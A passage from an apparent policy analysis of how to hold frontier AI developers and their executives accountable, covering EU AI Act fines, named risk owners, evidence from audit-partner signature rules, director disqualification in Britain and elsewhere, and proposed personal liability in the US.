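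A legislator could also require a company to hold a minimum level of assets or buy insurance before it trains a dangerous model. Shavell analysed both requirements as solutions to the judgment-proof problem. They can improve a company's decisions about whether to take a risk and how careful to be, but they may keep out small firms whose work would have been worth the risk. Hansmann and Kraakman's *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* questions the rule that shareholders can lose only what they invested. If shareholders had to cover the company's unpaid damages in proportion to their holdings, their other assets could also be used to pay, which could add a large amount if a developer had very rich backers.

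Coffee preferred an "equity fine", which the company would pay by issuing new shares to a fund for victims. The company would keep the cash it needs for wages and suppliers, so less of the punishment would fall on its workers. The idea suits AI developers whose value lies mostly in what investors expect them to earn later. A start-up with a turnover of EUR 50 million and a market value of EUR 10 billion faces a maximum fine of EUR 15 million under Article 101, or 0.15% of its value. A court that could order an equity fine might take 10%. An executive with 0.5% of the shares would then lose EUR 5 million, a tenth of her stake, but would still keep any bonus for launching on time.

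## Does naming a responsible person matter if only the company can be fined?

On a sceptical view, if the Commission can punish only the company, it may not matter whom the safety framework names as responsible for a risk. The company will compare the expected fine with the gain from an early launch, and the head of risk will do what the company pays her to do. Naming someone else in her place would not change the company's decisions.

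Krawiec (2003), in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, argued that such charts can even do harm. Much of American law reduces a company's liability if it has an "effective" internal compliance structure, meaning conduct codes and internal compliance programmes. She found little evidence that these structures reduce violations, and a growing body of evidence that they may be largely window-dressing. A company can easily copy the outward features of a good programme, and courts and regulators find it hard to judge whether the programme works, particularly after something has gone wrong. So a company that profits from breaking a rule can adopt a programme, receive a lighter penalty and keep breaking the rule. Honest companies also have to spend money on structures they may not need, in case an employee breaks the law anyway.

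Krawiec gave two reasons why a company might choose a compliance programme that doesn't work. The violation may be profitable, or managers may gain from it at the company's expense, and both can be true of an AI developer. A responsibility allocation is also very easy to imitate, since a company could fill in the four roles of Measure 8.1 in an afternoon. But Krawiec's evidence is more than twenty years old and concerns American compliance programmes, not the naming of individual executives. She also thought that most managers are sincere about preventing violations. For AI, her argument is mainly useful as a warning that regulators can see little from outside a company.

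### What a name can do without a penalty

Naming a responsible person could still change conduct in four ways. It could settle who has to act, expose that person to dismissal and a loss of reputation, give the regulator somebody to question, and create records that help prove the company negligent. How well each works depends partly on what the Commission has to prove about the company's fault. In *Deutsche Wohnen*, a data protection case, the Court of Justice held that a company is at fault if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was unlawful, whether or not it knew. The Court would probably apply the same test to AI developers.

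Naming a responsible person settles who has to act, even if that person faces no penalty. Suppose the research team assumes that the product team will test whether a model can help someone attack a power grid, and the product team assumes that the research team will. Neither team wants to skip the test, so assigning it to a named person is probably enough to get it done. The fault standard also gives the company a selfish reason to fix such gaps, because a developer that assigned nobody to an obvious risk would find it hard to deny negligence. But naming someone doesn't help when everybody already knows whose job the test is and the chief executive would rather launch without it.

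An employer has little reason to fire someone for an infringement that made money. Damage to the person's reputation depends on outsiders finding out who was responsible, but the Commission's decision need not mention the head of risk, and the Code doesn't require the company to publish its full allocation of responsibilities. Colleagues and future employers may still know who was in charge, which could matter a good deal in a field as small as frontier AI safety. A botched assessment could hurt someone known for caution but may help someone known for shipping on time.

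Naming a risk owner doesn't guarantee that the AI Office can question that person. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, a company's answers to information requests come from its lawyers or from the people whom the law or its statutes authorise to represent it, and the risk owner need not be among them. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August 2026, sets the procedural rules for evaluations and fines. It lets the Commission demand access to a model's weights and source code, including every level of access that the provider's own employees have, but doesn't give it a power to summon those employees. In competition cases, by contrast, Commission inspectors can ask any member of staff for explanations during an inspection. A provider facing a fine under these rules defends itself in writing, with at least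 21 days to respond and a limit of 50 pages plus annexes.

Naming a responsible person does let the AI Office make more specific written requests. Instead of asking how the company manages risk, it could request every evaluation that the head of risk sent to the board committee between March and June, which is harder to answer vaguely.

The last function, evidence, fits the EU fault standard best. Suppose the head of risk writes to the board committee that the power-grid test is incomplete, and the company releases the model the next day. The company could hardly argue that it was unaware of the problem. If no one had held the role, the Commission would have to piece together what the company knew from scattered messages, and the company might reply that no single team had the full picture. The Commission could still win, but a named role makes the case easier to prove. The company can't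 escape liability by blaming the head of risk, since her carelessness on its behalf counts against it. Her records also remain useful in later proceedings, when she may have changed jobs. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, and each investigative step restarts the clock, up to a limit of ten years (not counting time in court).

The same records can protect the company. A signed assessment by a well-qualified executive is evidence of care, so a company more interested in defending itself than in learning about risks will make sure to have one. Krawiec had the same worry about courts, but the Commission is better placed than they are because it can test the model and compare the results with what the executive signed. Testing can check a claim such as "the model cannot write working attack code", but it is less useful for judging what the company should have known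 on launch day, since researchers may discover new ways of drawing out a model's abilities months later. People may also write fewer or blander memos if those memos could become evidence.

### When regulators named the auditors

Nobody has compared AI companies that have a named risk owner with otherwise similar companies that don't. The closest natural experiment comes from auditing, where a senior accountant called the *engagement partner* leads each audit of a company's accounts. In Britain and America, the public report traditionally named only the audit firm, but both countries later required firms to disclose the partner's name too.

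The PCAOB, the American audit regulator, expected that naming audit partners would put their reputations at greater risk and so give them another reason to do good work. The accounting firms replied that partners already answered for their work through internal reviews, regulatory oversight and the threat of lawsuits. They also warned that naming one person would mislead investors because an audit is a team effort.

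Britain required partners to sign audit reports for financial years ending in April 2009 or later. Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, compared the first year under the rule with the year before, and British companies with matched companies in the United States and other European countries. Their main measure was *abnormal accruals*, the part of reported profit that comes from accounting estimates and isn't predicted by a statistical model of the business. Large abnormal accruals suggest that managers are manipulating the figures and the auditor is letting them. After the rule, abnormal accruals fell, fewer companies just met an earnings threshold, and auditors issued more qualified reports, in which they state a reservation about the accounts. Audit fees also rose. In a test with a comparison group and 2,104 observations, the accruals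 measure fell by 0.041, or about 4% of a company's total assets on the usual scale. Liu (2017), in *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts' Information*, found that the British rule also improved the information available to financial analysts, partly through better audits.

The American rule was weaker. From 31 January 2017, firms had to name the partner on Form AP, a separate form on the regulator's website, but partners still signed the audit report only in the firm's name. Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, found higher audit quality and higher fees in the first year. But they compared that year only with the one before, so another change in the economy could have produced the result.

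Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019) tried to remove that problem in *What's in a Name?* (Li had earlier found the British effect.) They first repeated the simple before-and-after comparison on between 2,203 and 3,226 American companies, depending on the measure. They then checked whether these companies had changed more than those in two comparison groups. The first group was large companies that had already named their audit partner in published material from shareholder meetings, so the rule revealed nothing new. The second was companies whose audit reports came out in the seven months before the rule took effect.

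| Measure | Before and after the rule | Compared with companies that had already named the partner | Compared with companies that reported just before the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal accruals, as a share of assets (lower is better) | −0.005* | −0.003 | 0.000 |
| Misstatement risk score, where 1 is average (lower is better) | −0.045* | +0.009 | +0.017 |
| Share of apparently wrong opinions on internal controls | +1.5 points* | +1.7 points | −1.9 points |
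| Audit fees | +3.9%* | +4.7%* | −0.9% |

*An asterisk marks a statistically significant change, at the 10% level or better.*

The apparent improvements in accruals and misstatement risk disappear once a comparison group is included. Across nine measures of audit quality, Cunningham and colleagues found a significant effect on only one, how quickly companies recognise bad news in their earnings. They found no significant effect when they used British companies as a third comparison group.

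A study can miss a real effect if its sample is too small, so the range of plausible effects also matters. For accruals, the 95% confidence interval for the comparison with companies that had already named their partner runs from −0.019 to +0.014. The British estimate of −0.041 is more than twice the largest improvement in that range. The American rule may have done some good, but probably much less than Carcello and Li found in Britain.

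### Why the results differ

Signing a report may affect people differently from appearing on a form. Steven Harris, a PCAOB board member, wanted partners to sign and regretted that they were instead "simply being identified in a newly developed form". Signing reminds a partner of her responsibility at the moment she approves the accounts, whereas her firm could file the form, called Form AP, up to 35 days after the audit report first appeared in an official filing. Accounting firms fought the form less than they fought signatures, partly because it raised fewer worries about legal liability.

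Evidence from the Netherlands suggests that requiring a signature is not enough. Blay, Notbohm and colleagues studied what happened when the country, which had no tradition of audit partners signing reports, began requiring them to do so. They used Britain as a comparison because it didn't adopt the rule at the same time. They detected no substantial change in audit quality on several measures, and their power tests suggest they would have detected an effect large enough to matter economically.

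Cunningham and colleagues also point out that American partners already faced more lawsuits and closer oversight than partners elsewhere. Partners who are already about as careful as fear can make them won't respond much to publicity. The study's subgroup results loosely fit this explanation, since abnormal accruals fell more where the client had weak internal controls or a high risk of litigation, which gave the partner more to worry about. But these were a few significant results among dozens of tests, and the other measures didn't confirm them.

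The British study may also overstate the effect. Its first year under the rule began just after the worst of the financial crisis, when companies' accounting estimates were changing for many reasons. The comparison with companies abroad removes this problem only if the crisis and the recovery affected both groups in the same way. Together, the studies support a modest effect in some settings and no effect in others.

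These studies are only a partial guide to AI companies. Every audit already had a partner in charge, and the client's management and audit committee knew who it was. The rules changed only what the public knew, so the studies test the effect of reputation and don't show whether it helps to put somebody in charge. The partners were also already subject to professional discipline, including personal sanctions from the PCAOB. The rules therefore added publicity to existing personal liability, whereas the Code's named duties carry no personal liability.

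The reputation effect seems to have been weak even in auditing. *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) reports that early studies found no significant market reaction when audit partners' names appeared on the PCAOB's website. Publicity may also affect who gets the job. *Audit Partner Identification, Assignment, and the Labor Market for Audit Talent*, by Deng, Kim and Ye, uses a theoretical model to show that an audit firm may deliberately mismatch partners and clients, even though this lowers audit quality, to hold back the careers of partners whom disclosure would make more visible. AI developers compete for talent at least as hard as audit firms do. If risk owners' names became public, a company might prefer to give the role to someone its rivals don't want, though the model isn't evidence that any company would.

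### Answering for the process or for the result

Psychologists have tested more directly whether people judge better when they expect to explain themselves. Lerner and Tetlock's review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), found that the answer depends heavily on the audience. People think hardest and most self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares about both accuracy and how people reached their judgment.

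People tend to shift their views towards what they know the audience wants to hear. If they have already committed to a decision, they put their effort into defending it. Accountability can also make some errors worse. For instance, people may give weight to irrelevant information because ignoring it would be hard to justify. The accounting firms similarly feared that named partners would add unnecessary procedures to protect themselves.

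These findings count against the sceptical view, because having to explain themselves changed how participants thought, even though they usually faced no other penalty. But participants also had little to lose by being honest. A head of risk who reports that a model isn't ready may lose her bonus and her influence, and no laboratory study reproduces that pressure.

The research also suggests that it matters who reads her assessment. If its first reader is a chief executive who has announced a launch date, she knows which conclusion would please him. An AI Office expert who wants to know how she tested the model is much closer to the kind of audience that improves judgment. A board committee could be either kind, depending on whether its members understand the tests and whether they have already told investors about the launch.

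Several earlier experiments found that judging people only on results can backfire. In one, Simonson and Staw (1992) had students put marketing money into a product that then did badly. Students who expected to be evaluated on how they made their decisions put less additional money into the product than those who expected to be evaluated on the results. An executive who has spent two years on a model may be similarly inclined to keep going when a late test goes wrong.

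Later studies of process accountability had mixed results. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) found that process accountability improved judgment in simple tasks, where each piece of evidence adds separately to the answer, but not in tasks where the pieces of evidence interact. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to different kinds of accountability. People held accountable for their accuracy made better forecasts than people held accountable for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. But those held accountable for their reasoning shared knowledge more usefully, and holding people accountable for both combined some of the benefits.

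Unlike people who manage AI risk, forecasters in a tournament regularly find out whether they were right. A head of risk who approves ten models without a disaster has learned very little about her judgment, because such disasters are rare. Judging her on catastrophes alone would mostly reward luck, and judging her on process alone can miss poor judgment, since the risks of a large model surely involve many interacting pieces of evidence that a tidy procedure can overlook. A company could get some of the benefit of both by asking her to predict things it can soon check, such as how often outside testers will get past a safeguard or how many incidents users will report in the first month.

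Article 101 is closer to process accountability, because a company can be fined for a poor risk assessment even if nobody gets hurt. But the company decides what its executives are accountable for. If it ties their bonuses to the launch date, they will be accountable for a result unrelated to safety.

### What to expect of a named risk owner

The most likely benefit of naming a risk owner at an AI developer is that the company neglects fewer tasks because each team thought another was responsible. Required tests and incident reports should arrive more reliably, and the company should keep better records of who knew what. The audit studies didn't test this, but it requires only that people do a job once they know it is theirs. The gains may be larger than in auditing, since AI safety work is a much younger profession with more room to improve. Naming an owner will probably also add checking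 and paperwork, as the higher audit fees suggest.

Naming a responsible person will probably not, by itself, stop a launch that the chief executive wants. One sign of better auditing in Britain was a rise in qualified reports, which an audit partner can issue even if the client objects. A head of risk has no comparable power unless the company gives it to her. Naming her should therefore matter more if no model can ship without her signature than if she only advises the people who decide. It should matter even more if she knows in advance that the AI Office will read her reasoning.

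The named person has less to fear than an audit partner or a senior British banker, whose regulators can sanction them personally. She is likely to be diligent when that takes little effort, but to give way more often than an auditor would when diligence would delay a release worth hundreds of millions of euros.

The AI Office could check this prediction against the records it is entitled to request. It could count how often a risk owner objected to a release, and how often the company then ran more tests, delayed the launch or went ahead anyway. A risk owner who never objects may work for a careful company, so the AI Office would also have to test some of the models she approved.

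## Would barring directors from office work against AI companies?

A head of risk who drops her objections to keep a launch on schedule can, at worst, lose her job at one company. The law could go further by letting a court bar her, or the chief executive who overruled her, from running any company for several years. None of the AI laws in the EU, California, New York or Illinois contains such a power, and no government or legislator appears to have formally proposed disqualifying directors for breaching duties on AI risk. The best evidence on such bans comes from other fields, especially in Britain, where the competition authority seeks to ban directors whose companies break competition law.

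### How a British ban works

Britain often disqualifies directors. Ingham (2026), in *Covid support abuse behind more than half of 3,280 director bans*, counts 3,280 disqualifications of all kinds since 2023. The *Company Directors Disqualification Act 1986* provides the legal basis, and Parliament extended it in 2003 to cover breaches of competition law.

Under those sections, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), or a sector regulator such as Ofcom, gives the director notice and a chance to respond, then applies to the High Court (in Scotland, the Court of Session). The court must impose a ban if the company broke competition law and the director's conduct makes him or her unfit to be involved in managing a company. In judging unfitness, the court must consider whether the director contributed to the breach, had reasonable grounds to suspect it and did nothing, or ought to have known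 about it. A director can contribute without knowing that the conduct was a breach.

Suppose the same test applied to a developer that released a model without finishing the power-grid evaluation. The chief executive who chose the launch date contributed to the breach. A board member who read the head of risk's warning and did nothing had grounds to suspect it. Another board member, who never asked whether anyone had tested the model, arguably ought to have known about the breach.

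A ban can last up to 15 years. According to the CMA's *Guidance on Competition Disqualification Orders* (2019), a banned person cannot be a director or take part, "directly or indirectly", in the promotion, formation or management of a company without the court's permission. Breaching a ban is a crime with a maximum sentence of two years in prison, and it makes the offender personally liable for the company's relevant debts. Bans vary a lot in length. The CMA's *Supply of precast concrete drainage products* records bans of 12 and 11 years for two directors in 2021, while a managing director in an office fit-out cartel got 18 months.

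Directors can avoid a trial by giving an *undertaking*, a binding promise to stay out of management that has the same effect as a court order. Nicholas Brown, a demolition company director who admitted his part in rigging bids, gave one in May 2023. According to the High Court's *Brown v CMA*, he accepted a seven-year ban, while the CMA would have sought eight years at trial. The bid-rigging had ended by June 2018, and his ban started in July 2023, at least five years later. An AI developer could release several generations of models in that time, so a ban that starts this late does little to protect anyone from the person who made the original mistake.

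The CMA also uses these bans sparingly. In a paper for the OECD, it described the power as "essentially unused" until December 2016. Its last published count, in *Demolition company director disqualified for 7 years for bid rigging*, was 29 bans by May 2023. *Bitter medicine for Cinven*, a late 2025 commentary by the law firm Bristows, still gives 29, or about three a year since December 2016.

Britain's leniency rule for directors would suit AI well. The CMA normally doesn't seek bans against directors of a company that has received *leniency*, meaning immunity or a lower fine in return for reporting a cartel and cooperating, unless they opposed the application or failed to cooperate. A director who knows about a breach therefore has a personal reason to push the company to confess. Cartel members also fear that a rival will confess first, whereas a developer hiding a bad test result has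 no such rival. But the CMA's *Lessons learnt after demolition companies fined over £60 million for bid-rigging* explains that individuals can sometimes win protection by coming forward on their own. Under a similar rule for AI, two executives who had both seen the bad result would each have to worry that the other would report it first.

### Removing a person or deterring the rest

A ban can protect the public from someone who would do the same thing again, and it can deter others in similar jobs. British law combines these purposes. The court considers whether the director is unfit, but the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) also considers the deterrent effect on the market and more widely when it decides whether to apply for a disqualification order.

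For AI developers, a ban may serve one of its two purposes, removal and deterrence, without serving the other. If a chief executive rushed a launch because investors were about to pull out, removing her achieves little, because her successor will face the same investors. The ban may still be worth having as a deterrent, because it would give every other chief executive in the industry a reason to resist such pressure. If one unusually reckless person caused the trouble, removing that person is useful even if it deters nobody else.

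A company can't undo a ban by reimbursing the executive, as it can with a personal fine. An executive who earns EUR 2 million a year and is banned for five years loses at most EUR 10 million in pay. A large developer could easily replace that money, but it couldn't give her back the position. Under British law, even a consulting role might breach the ban if it involved her in management. Directors' insurance can pay for lawyers to fight the case, but it can't return her to office. A ban can also deter people whom fines hardly affect. A billionaire founder wouldn't notice a fine of EUR 1 million, but might care a great deal about missing two years of a race to build the most capable models.

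Even the prospect of a ban can lead an executive to step aside. In 2025 the CMA was reportedly considering bans for two senior executives of Cinven, a private equity firm that had owned a drug company fined for overcharging the National Health Service. Private Equity Wire reported that one of them stepped aside because of the uncertainty, although no court had ruled on his conduct and both men denied the allegations. The threat of a ban is a strong deterrent, but it would affect an executive who had done nothing wrong just as much.

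Companies have said that they fear director disqualification more than fines. In 2007 Deloitte surveyed 202 companies for *The Deterrent Effect of Competition Enforcement by the OFT*, a report for the Office of Fair Trading, the CMA's predecessor. The companies ranked five sanctions by their importance in deterring breaches of competition law, from most to least important: criminal penalties, disqualification, bad publicity, fines and private claims for damages. Fines came fourth even though British competition fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, more than three times the cap in Article 101 of the AI Act.

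The timing of the survey makes this result hard to interpret. In 2007 the competition authority had not yet secured any disqualifications, and the first convictions for the British cartel offence came only in 2008. So the companies gave the top two places to penalties that nobody had yet suffered under these laws. Perhaps the threat was enough, or perhaps they ranked the penalties by how unpleasant each would be and ignored the odds of being punished, which also matter for deterrence. The ranking also doesn't show how far disqualification came ahead of fines, and managers may give answers that make them sound law-abiding. The survey is decent evidence that senior people care about personal consequences, but it can't show how many infringements a ban would prevent.

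Disqualification may also deter AI executives less than it deters price-fixers. People who fix prices usually know they are breaking the law, and Brown admitted he had understood his conduct was wrong. An executive who approves a thin risk assessment may sincerely believe it is good enough. A penalty can't deter her from something she doesn't think she is doing, though it might make her ask more questions before she signs.

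### Bans in digital law

Britain has already extended its competition bans for directors to part of the technology industry. Section 99 of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Director disqualification*, adds a new ground for a ban: breaches of the special rules for firms with "strategic market status", a label for the most powerful digital companies. The CMA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) lists the first three designations, which cover Google's search business and the mobile ecosystems of Google and Apple. Google is also a leading AI developer. In principle, a British court can ban one of its directors over a breach of the rules on search, but not over a failure to test a dangerous model.

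NIS2, the EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, contains a different kind of ban. Article 32(5) applies to "essential entities", such as large energy, cloud-computing and data-centre companies. It doesn't cover the less critical "important" entities (DLA Piper, 2025), and public administrations are also exempt. The authority must first try ordinary measures, such as warnings and binding instructions. If those don't work, it sets a deadline. The authority can ask the competent body or court to suspend a manager at chief executive or legal representative level only if the company misses that deadline (Advisera, *NIS 2 Chapter 7 Article 32*).

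The suspension applies only to managerial functions "in that entity" (Prighter's *Chapter 7 (Art. 31 — 37)*), and it ends when the company does what the authority asked. A suspended chief executive could immediately start running another company. The measure is meant to force a stubborn company to comply, and it neither punishes past conduct nor removes a dangerous manager from the industry. The preamble, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Recital NIS2 133*, stresses its severity. Member states had until October 2024 to write NIS2 into national law, but many were late, and no suspension under Article 32(5) has become widely known.

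A similar rule could fit well with the AI Act's enforcement powers. If a provider ignored a request to reduce a serious risk, the Commission could seek the suspension of whoever controls releases. That would harm the provider's customers less than taking the model off the market. But it wouldn't help with a risk assessment that the company had done badly and then corrected, because the company would no longer have a deadline to meet.

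China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, goes further. For serious violations, Article 66 lets the authorities fine a company up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover. They can also fine the people directly responsible between 100,000 and 1 million yuan each, and bar them for a period from serving as directors, supervisors, senior managers or data protection officers of relevant companies. In July 2022 the Chinese internet regulator fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8.026 billion yuan under this law and two others. It fined the chief executive and the president 1 million yuan each, about an eight-thousandth of the company's penalty. It announced no ban on either of them, though a ban would surely have hurt them more than the fine.

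| Law | Who can lose office | What must happen first | Length | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK competition disqualification | Directors, including people who act as directors without the title | The company breaks competition law and the director is unfit | Up to 15 years | 29 people by late 2025 |
| EU NIS2, Article 32(5) | Managers at chief executive or legal representative level | An essential entity misses the authority's deadline | Until the company complies | None widely known |
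| China's Personal Information Protection Law, Article 66 | People directly responsible | A serious violation | A period the authorities set | Personal fines at Didi, but no announced ban |

### Who runs an AI developer?

Bristows points out that most of the British competition bans fell on directors of smaller companies, who often knew about the wrongdoing and had started it themselves. The leaders of a large AI developer would be harder to ban, and the CMA has had difficulty banning leaders of larger companies. It announced proceedings against seven directors of four drug companies, including the chief executive of Alliance Pharma, a listed company (*UK CMA launches High Court disqualification order against Alliance Pharma CEO*). In May 2024 a tribunal quashed the finding against the companies, so the disqualification applications failed too, according to Lexis+'s *Advanz Pharma Corp. Limited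 & Others v CMA*.

In a separate case in July 2026, the CMA said it would ask the High Court to ban a former chief executive of Advanz from serving as a director over drug prices charged between 2009 and 2017. He told Chemist+Druggist that he had every confidence in his defence (*CMA seeks to disqualify ex-pharma CEO over thyroid drug prices*). A ban for AI breaches could face similar delays if it also depended on first proving that the company had broken the law, especially while lawyers still dispute what the AI Act covers.

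Founders present a different difficulty, because a founder who is barred from office keeps their shares. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so he could still choose its directors if a court barred him from managing the company. British law deals with part of this problem. It treats anyone whose instructions a company's directors are accustomed to following as a *shadow director*, so a ban can reach a person who has no seat on the board. A manager who knowingly acts on a banned person's instructions also becomes personally liable for the company's relevant debts. A stand-in chief executive would therefore have good reason to refuse the founder's instructions. But she would know that he could replace her at the next shareholders' meeting, and she might guess what he wanted and do it without being told.

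Legislators could close this gap by suspending the founder's votes, or having an independent trustee cast them, while the ban lasts. EU banking supervisors can already suspend the voting rights of a large shareholder whose influence threatens a bank's sound management. For a founder with voting control, losing those votes would probably matter more than losing the title of chief executive.

Elon Musk's 2018 settlement with the SEC, the American securities regulator, illustrates how someone can give up a title and still run the company. The SEC had accused him of misleading Tesla's investors and had asked a court to bar him from serving as an officer or director of any public company. Under the settlement, he stepped down as chairman for at least three years but remained chief executive.

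A leader's influence doesn't always depend on shares either. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back as chief executive within five days. Employees couldn't reverse a court order by threatening to leave. A broad ban would also stop a dismissed leader from running a new company that the employees moved to, at least where the order applied, but they could still ask the leader for advice.

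The biggest weakness of a European ban may be its territorial reach. Many leading developers are American, and their chief executives need not hold any post in an EU company. The AI Act requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative there, but banning someone in California from managing that representative would not change how the company builds its models. The EU also has no general disqualification law. Member states run their own systems and may refuse to accept a director whom another member state has banned. Britain's definition of a company is wider and includes foreign companies that a British court could wind up, but a prosecutor would still find it hard to punish a breach by someone who stays in San Francisco.

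People with great power over a model may also not be directors. Under the Code of Practice, the head of research can own a systemic risk without sitting on the board. A British competition ban would apply to her only if she in effect acted as a director. The Chinese law is better on this point because it covers the people directly responsible, whatever their rank, but this also makes it easier to punish a junior employee in place of the boss.

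A ban on functions could deal with several of these problems. An order could bar someone from approving the training or release of any model with systemic risk, rather than from holding directorships. It would apply equally to a chief executive, a head of research or a controlling shareholder. The EU could enforce it through the provider, by allowing a model to be sold in Europe only if the banned person had no part in the decision to release it. The Commission has no such power today, so this would need new legislation. It would also need good records, because an outsider can't easily tell who made a decision. The responsibility allocation in a signatory's safety framework would be a starting point. A rule like Britain's on acting under a banned person's instructions could discourage executives from signing whatever a banned founder wanted.

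### When the banned person knows the most

Removing a leader can also remove knowledge that keeps a model safe. A research chief who skipped steps in one evaluation may still understand the model's weaknesses better than anyone else at the company, and her replacement could need months to catch up.

British courts face a milder version of this problem when a banned director asks for permission to keep working. In December 2019 the High Court let two directors from the Fourfront Group, the fit-out business in the office cartel, continue in limited roles. Bristows' *The CMA’s director disqualification power* explains that the court relied on their strategic importance to the companies and the harm their absence might cause. Linklaters' *Personal responsibility for cartels* interpreted the ruling as an implicit limit on the CMA's power. The two directors had fairly short bans, one of two years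 and nine months and the other of 18 months, according to Competition Policy International's *UK* (2019). Brown, who was banned for seven years, made a similar request, but the court refused it because the public interest outweighed the private interests in keeping him, as Macfarlanes' *High Court denies director's bid to stay in office after cartel disqualification* reports.

A court could handle an AI case in the same way. It might let the research chief keep improving safeguards while somebody else decided on releases, with regular reports to the regulator. But every developer might claim that its leaders were indispensable, and few judges could tell whether that was true. A company would even benefit from keeping crucial safety knowledge in one person's head, since that person would be harder to ban. A regulator could weaken claims of indispensability in advance by requiring developers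 to document their safety work and train a deputy for everyone who can approve a release.

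## What personal liability has been proposed for AI executives?

A ban removes an executive from her position but doesn't fine or imprison her. Since 2024, American legislators have proposed stronger penalties, including prison, and some economists and investors have also argued for them. As of early December 2026, none of these proposals had become law. They differ mainly in what the executive must have done to be punished: lied to the authorities, failed to prevent harm, released a model she knew was dangerous, or built a kind of system that the law forbids.

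### What executives already risk

Ordinary criminal law applies to AI executives. An American executive who knowingly lies to a federal agency about a safety test, for example, can go to prison for up to five years, but it is much harder to punish her for the danger the AI poses.

The strictest American rule on executives comes from food safety law. In 1971 inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found rodents in a Baltimore warehouse belonging to Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. The company's president, John Park, had already received a letter about similar conditions in Philadelphia. He said he had left sanitation to subordinates he trusted. A jury convicted him anyway, and the Supreme Court upheld the conviction in *United States v. Park* (1975).

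Under this *responsible corporate officer doctrine*, prosecutors have to show that an officer's position gave him the authority to prevent or correct the violation, and that he didn't do so. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026), by a former policy adviser, explains that the officer need not have committed the act or known of it, but can defend himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent it. Park's fine was only $250, but judges can impose up to a year in prison for a first offence. In 2015, two executives of an Iowa egg company received three months each after a salmonella outbreak, although the government did not claim they had known the eggs were contaminated.

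If the doctrine covered AI models, a chief executive could not excuse an unfinished power-grid test by saying that the head of risk was in charge of it. But the doctrine only extends liability for existing crimes, mostly in food, drug and environmental law. No American statute makes it a crime to release a poorly tested general-purpose model, and the penalties in the California, New York and Illinois laws are civil. Executives who sell AI systems as medical devices come under the FDA's rules, but those companies are a small part of the industry.

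Shareholders can also sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee it, under the Delaware company law that governs OpenAI and Anthropic. The rule is named after *Caremark*, a 1996 case. Directors are liable only if they made no real attempt to set up a system for reporting risks to the board, or if they set one up and then consciously ignored it. Shareholders have to prove bad faith, which means more than carelessness.

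In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let such a suit proceed against directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, after a listeria outbreak killed three people. The board had no committee or regular process for overseeing food safety, the most important risk in its business. Safety testing is probably just as central for a frontier AI developer. A board with the kind of risk committee described in the Code of Practice would pass the first *Caremark* test, but reports to that committee could help shareholders show that the board failed the second. A director who read a warning from the head of risk and did nothing would be more exposed to liability than one who never saw it. Since a 2023 ruling about McDonald's, officers have owed a similar duty within their own areas, so shareholders could also sue the head of risk.

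*Caremark* liability is meant to protect the company, and the public benefits only indirectly. Delaware courts don't let directors knowingly break the law for profit, but any damages go to the company and depend on what it lost. If an early launch earned EUR 1 billion and led to a EUR 600 million fine, shareholders would struggle to show that the company lost money. Boeing's directors settled a suit over their oversight of the 737 MAX for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

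In the EU, national criminal law applies alongside the AI Act. If a model contributed to someone's death, prosecutors in many member states could consider charging individuals with negligent homicide. Italian prosecutors charged managers after a fire killed seven workers at a ThyssenKrupp steel plant in Turin in 2007. The head of the Italian subsidiary, who had put off spending on fire safety, was sentenced to nine years and eight months.

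Italy's Law 132/2025, in force since 10 October 2025, made spreading harmful deepfakes a crime punishable by one to five years in prison, and it allows longer sentences for other crimes committed with AI. Those provisions target people who misuse AI, but Article 24 is more relevant to the executives who build it. It gave the government twelve months to create offences for failing to adopt or update safety measures when producing, marketing or professionally using AI systems, if the failure puts life, public safety or national security in concrete danger. Prosecutors would have to prove intent or negligence, and the rules on individual liability would have to reflect how much control a person actually had over the system.

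Unlike most of the American proposals, such an offence would let a court punish an executive before anyone got hurt. But Article 24 is an instruction to the government, and nobody can commit the offence unless a decree defines it.

### Lying to the authorities

The narrowest way to make executives personally liable is to have them sign a statement and punish them if they know it is false. California came close to this with SB 1047, a broader predecessor of the state's current AI law. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to send the attorney general a yearly statement of compliance signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. In it, the officer would have had to assess the harm the model could do and the risk that the company's safety protocol would fail to prevent it, and describe how compliance was checked, including which materials the officer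 reviewed.

Earlier versions of California's SB 1047 put the developer's certification under penalty of perjury, which carries two to four years in prison in the state. Opponents argued that developers could go to jail over honest mistakes about a new technology. This fear was exaggerated, since perjury requires a knowing falsehood. The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, nevertheless removed the criminal penalties in August 2024. The final text kept the signature requirement with only civil penalties, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the following month. SB 53, which became law a year later, bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk but doesn't require an officer's signature.

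Requiring an officer's signature might do some good even without a personal penalty, although the evidence from auditing is mixed. SB 1047 would have gone further by also requiring the officer to list what she had read, which would probably have led her to read at least some material.

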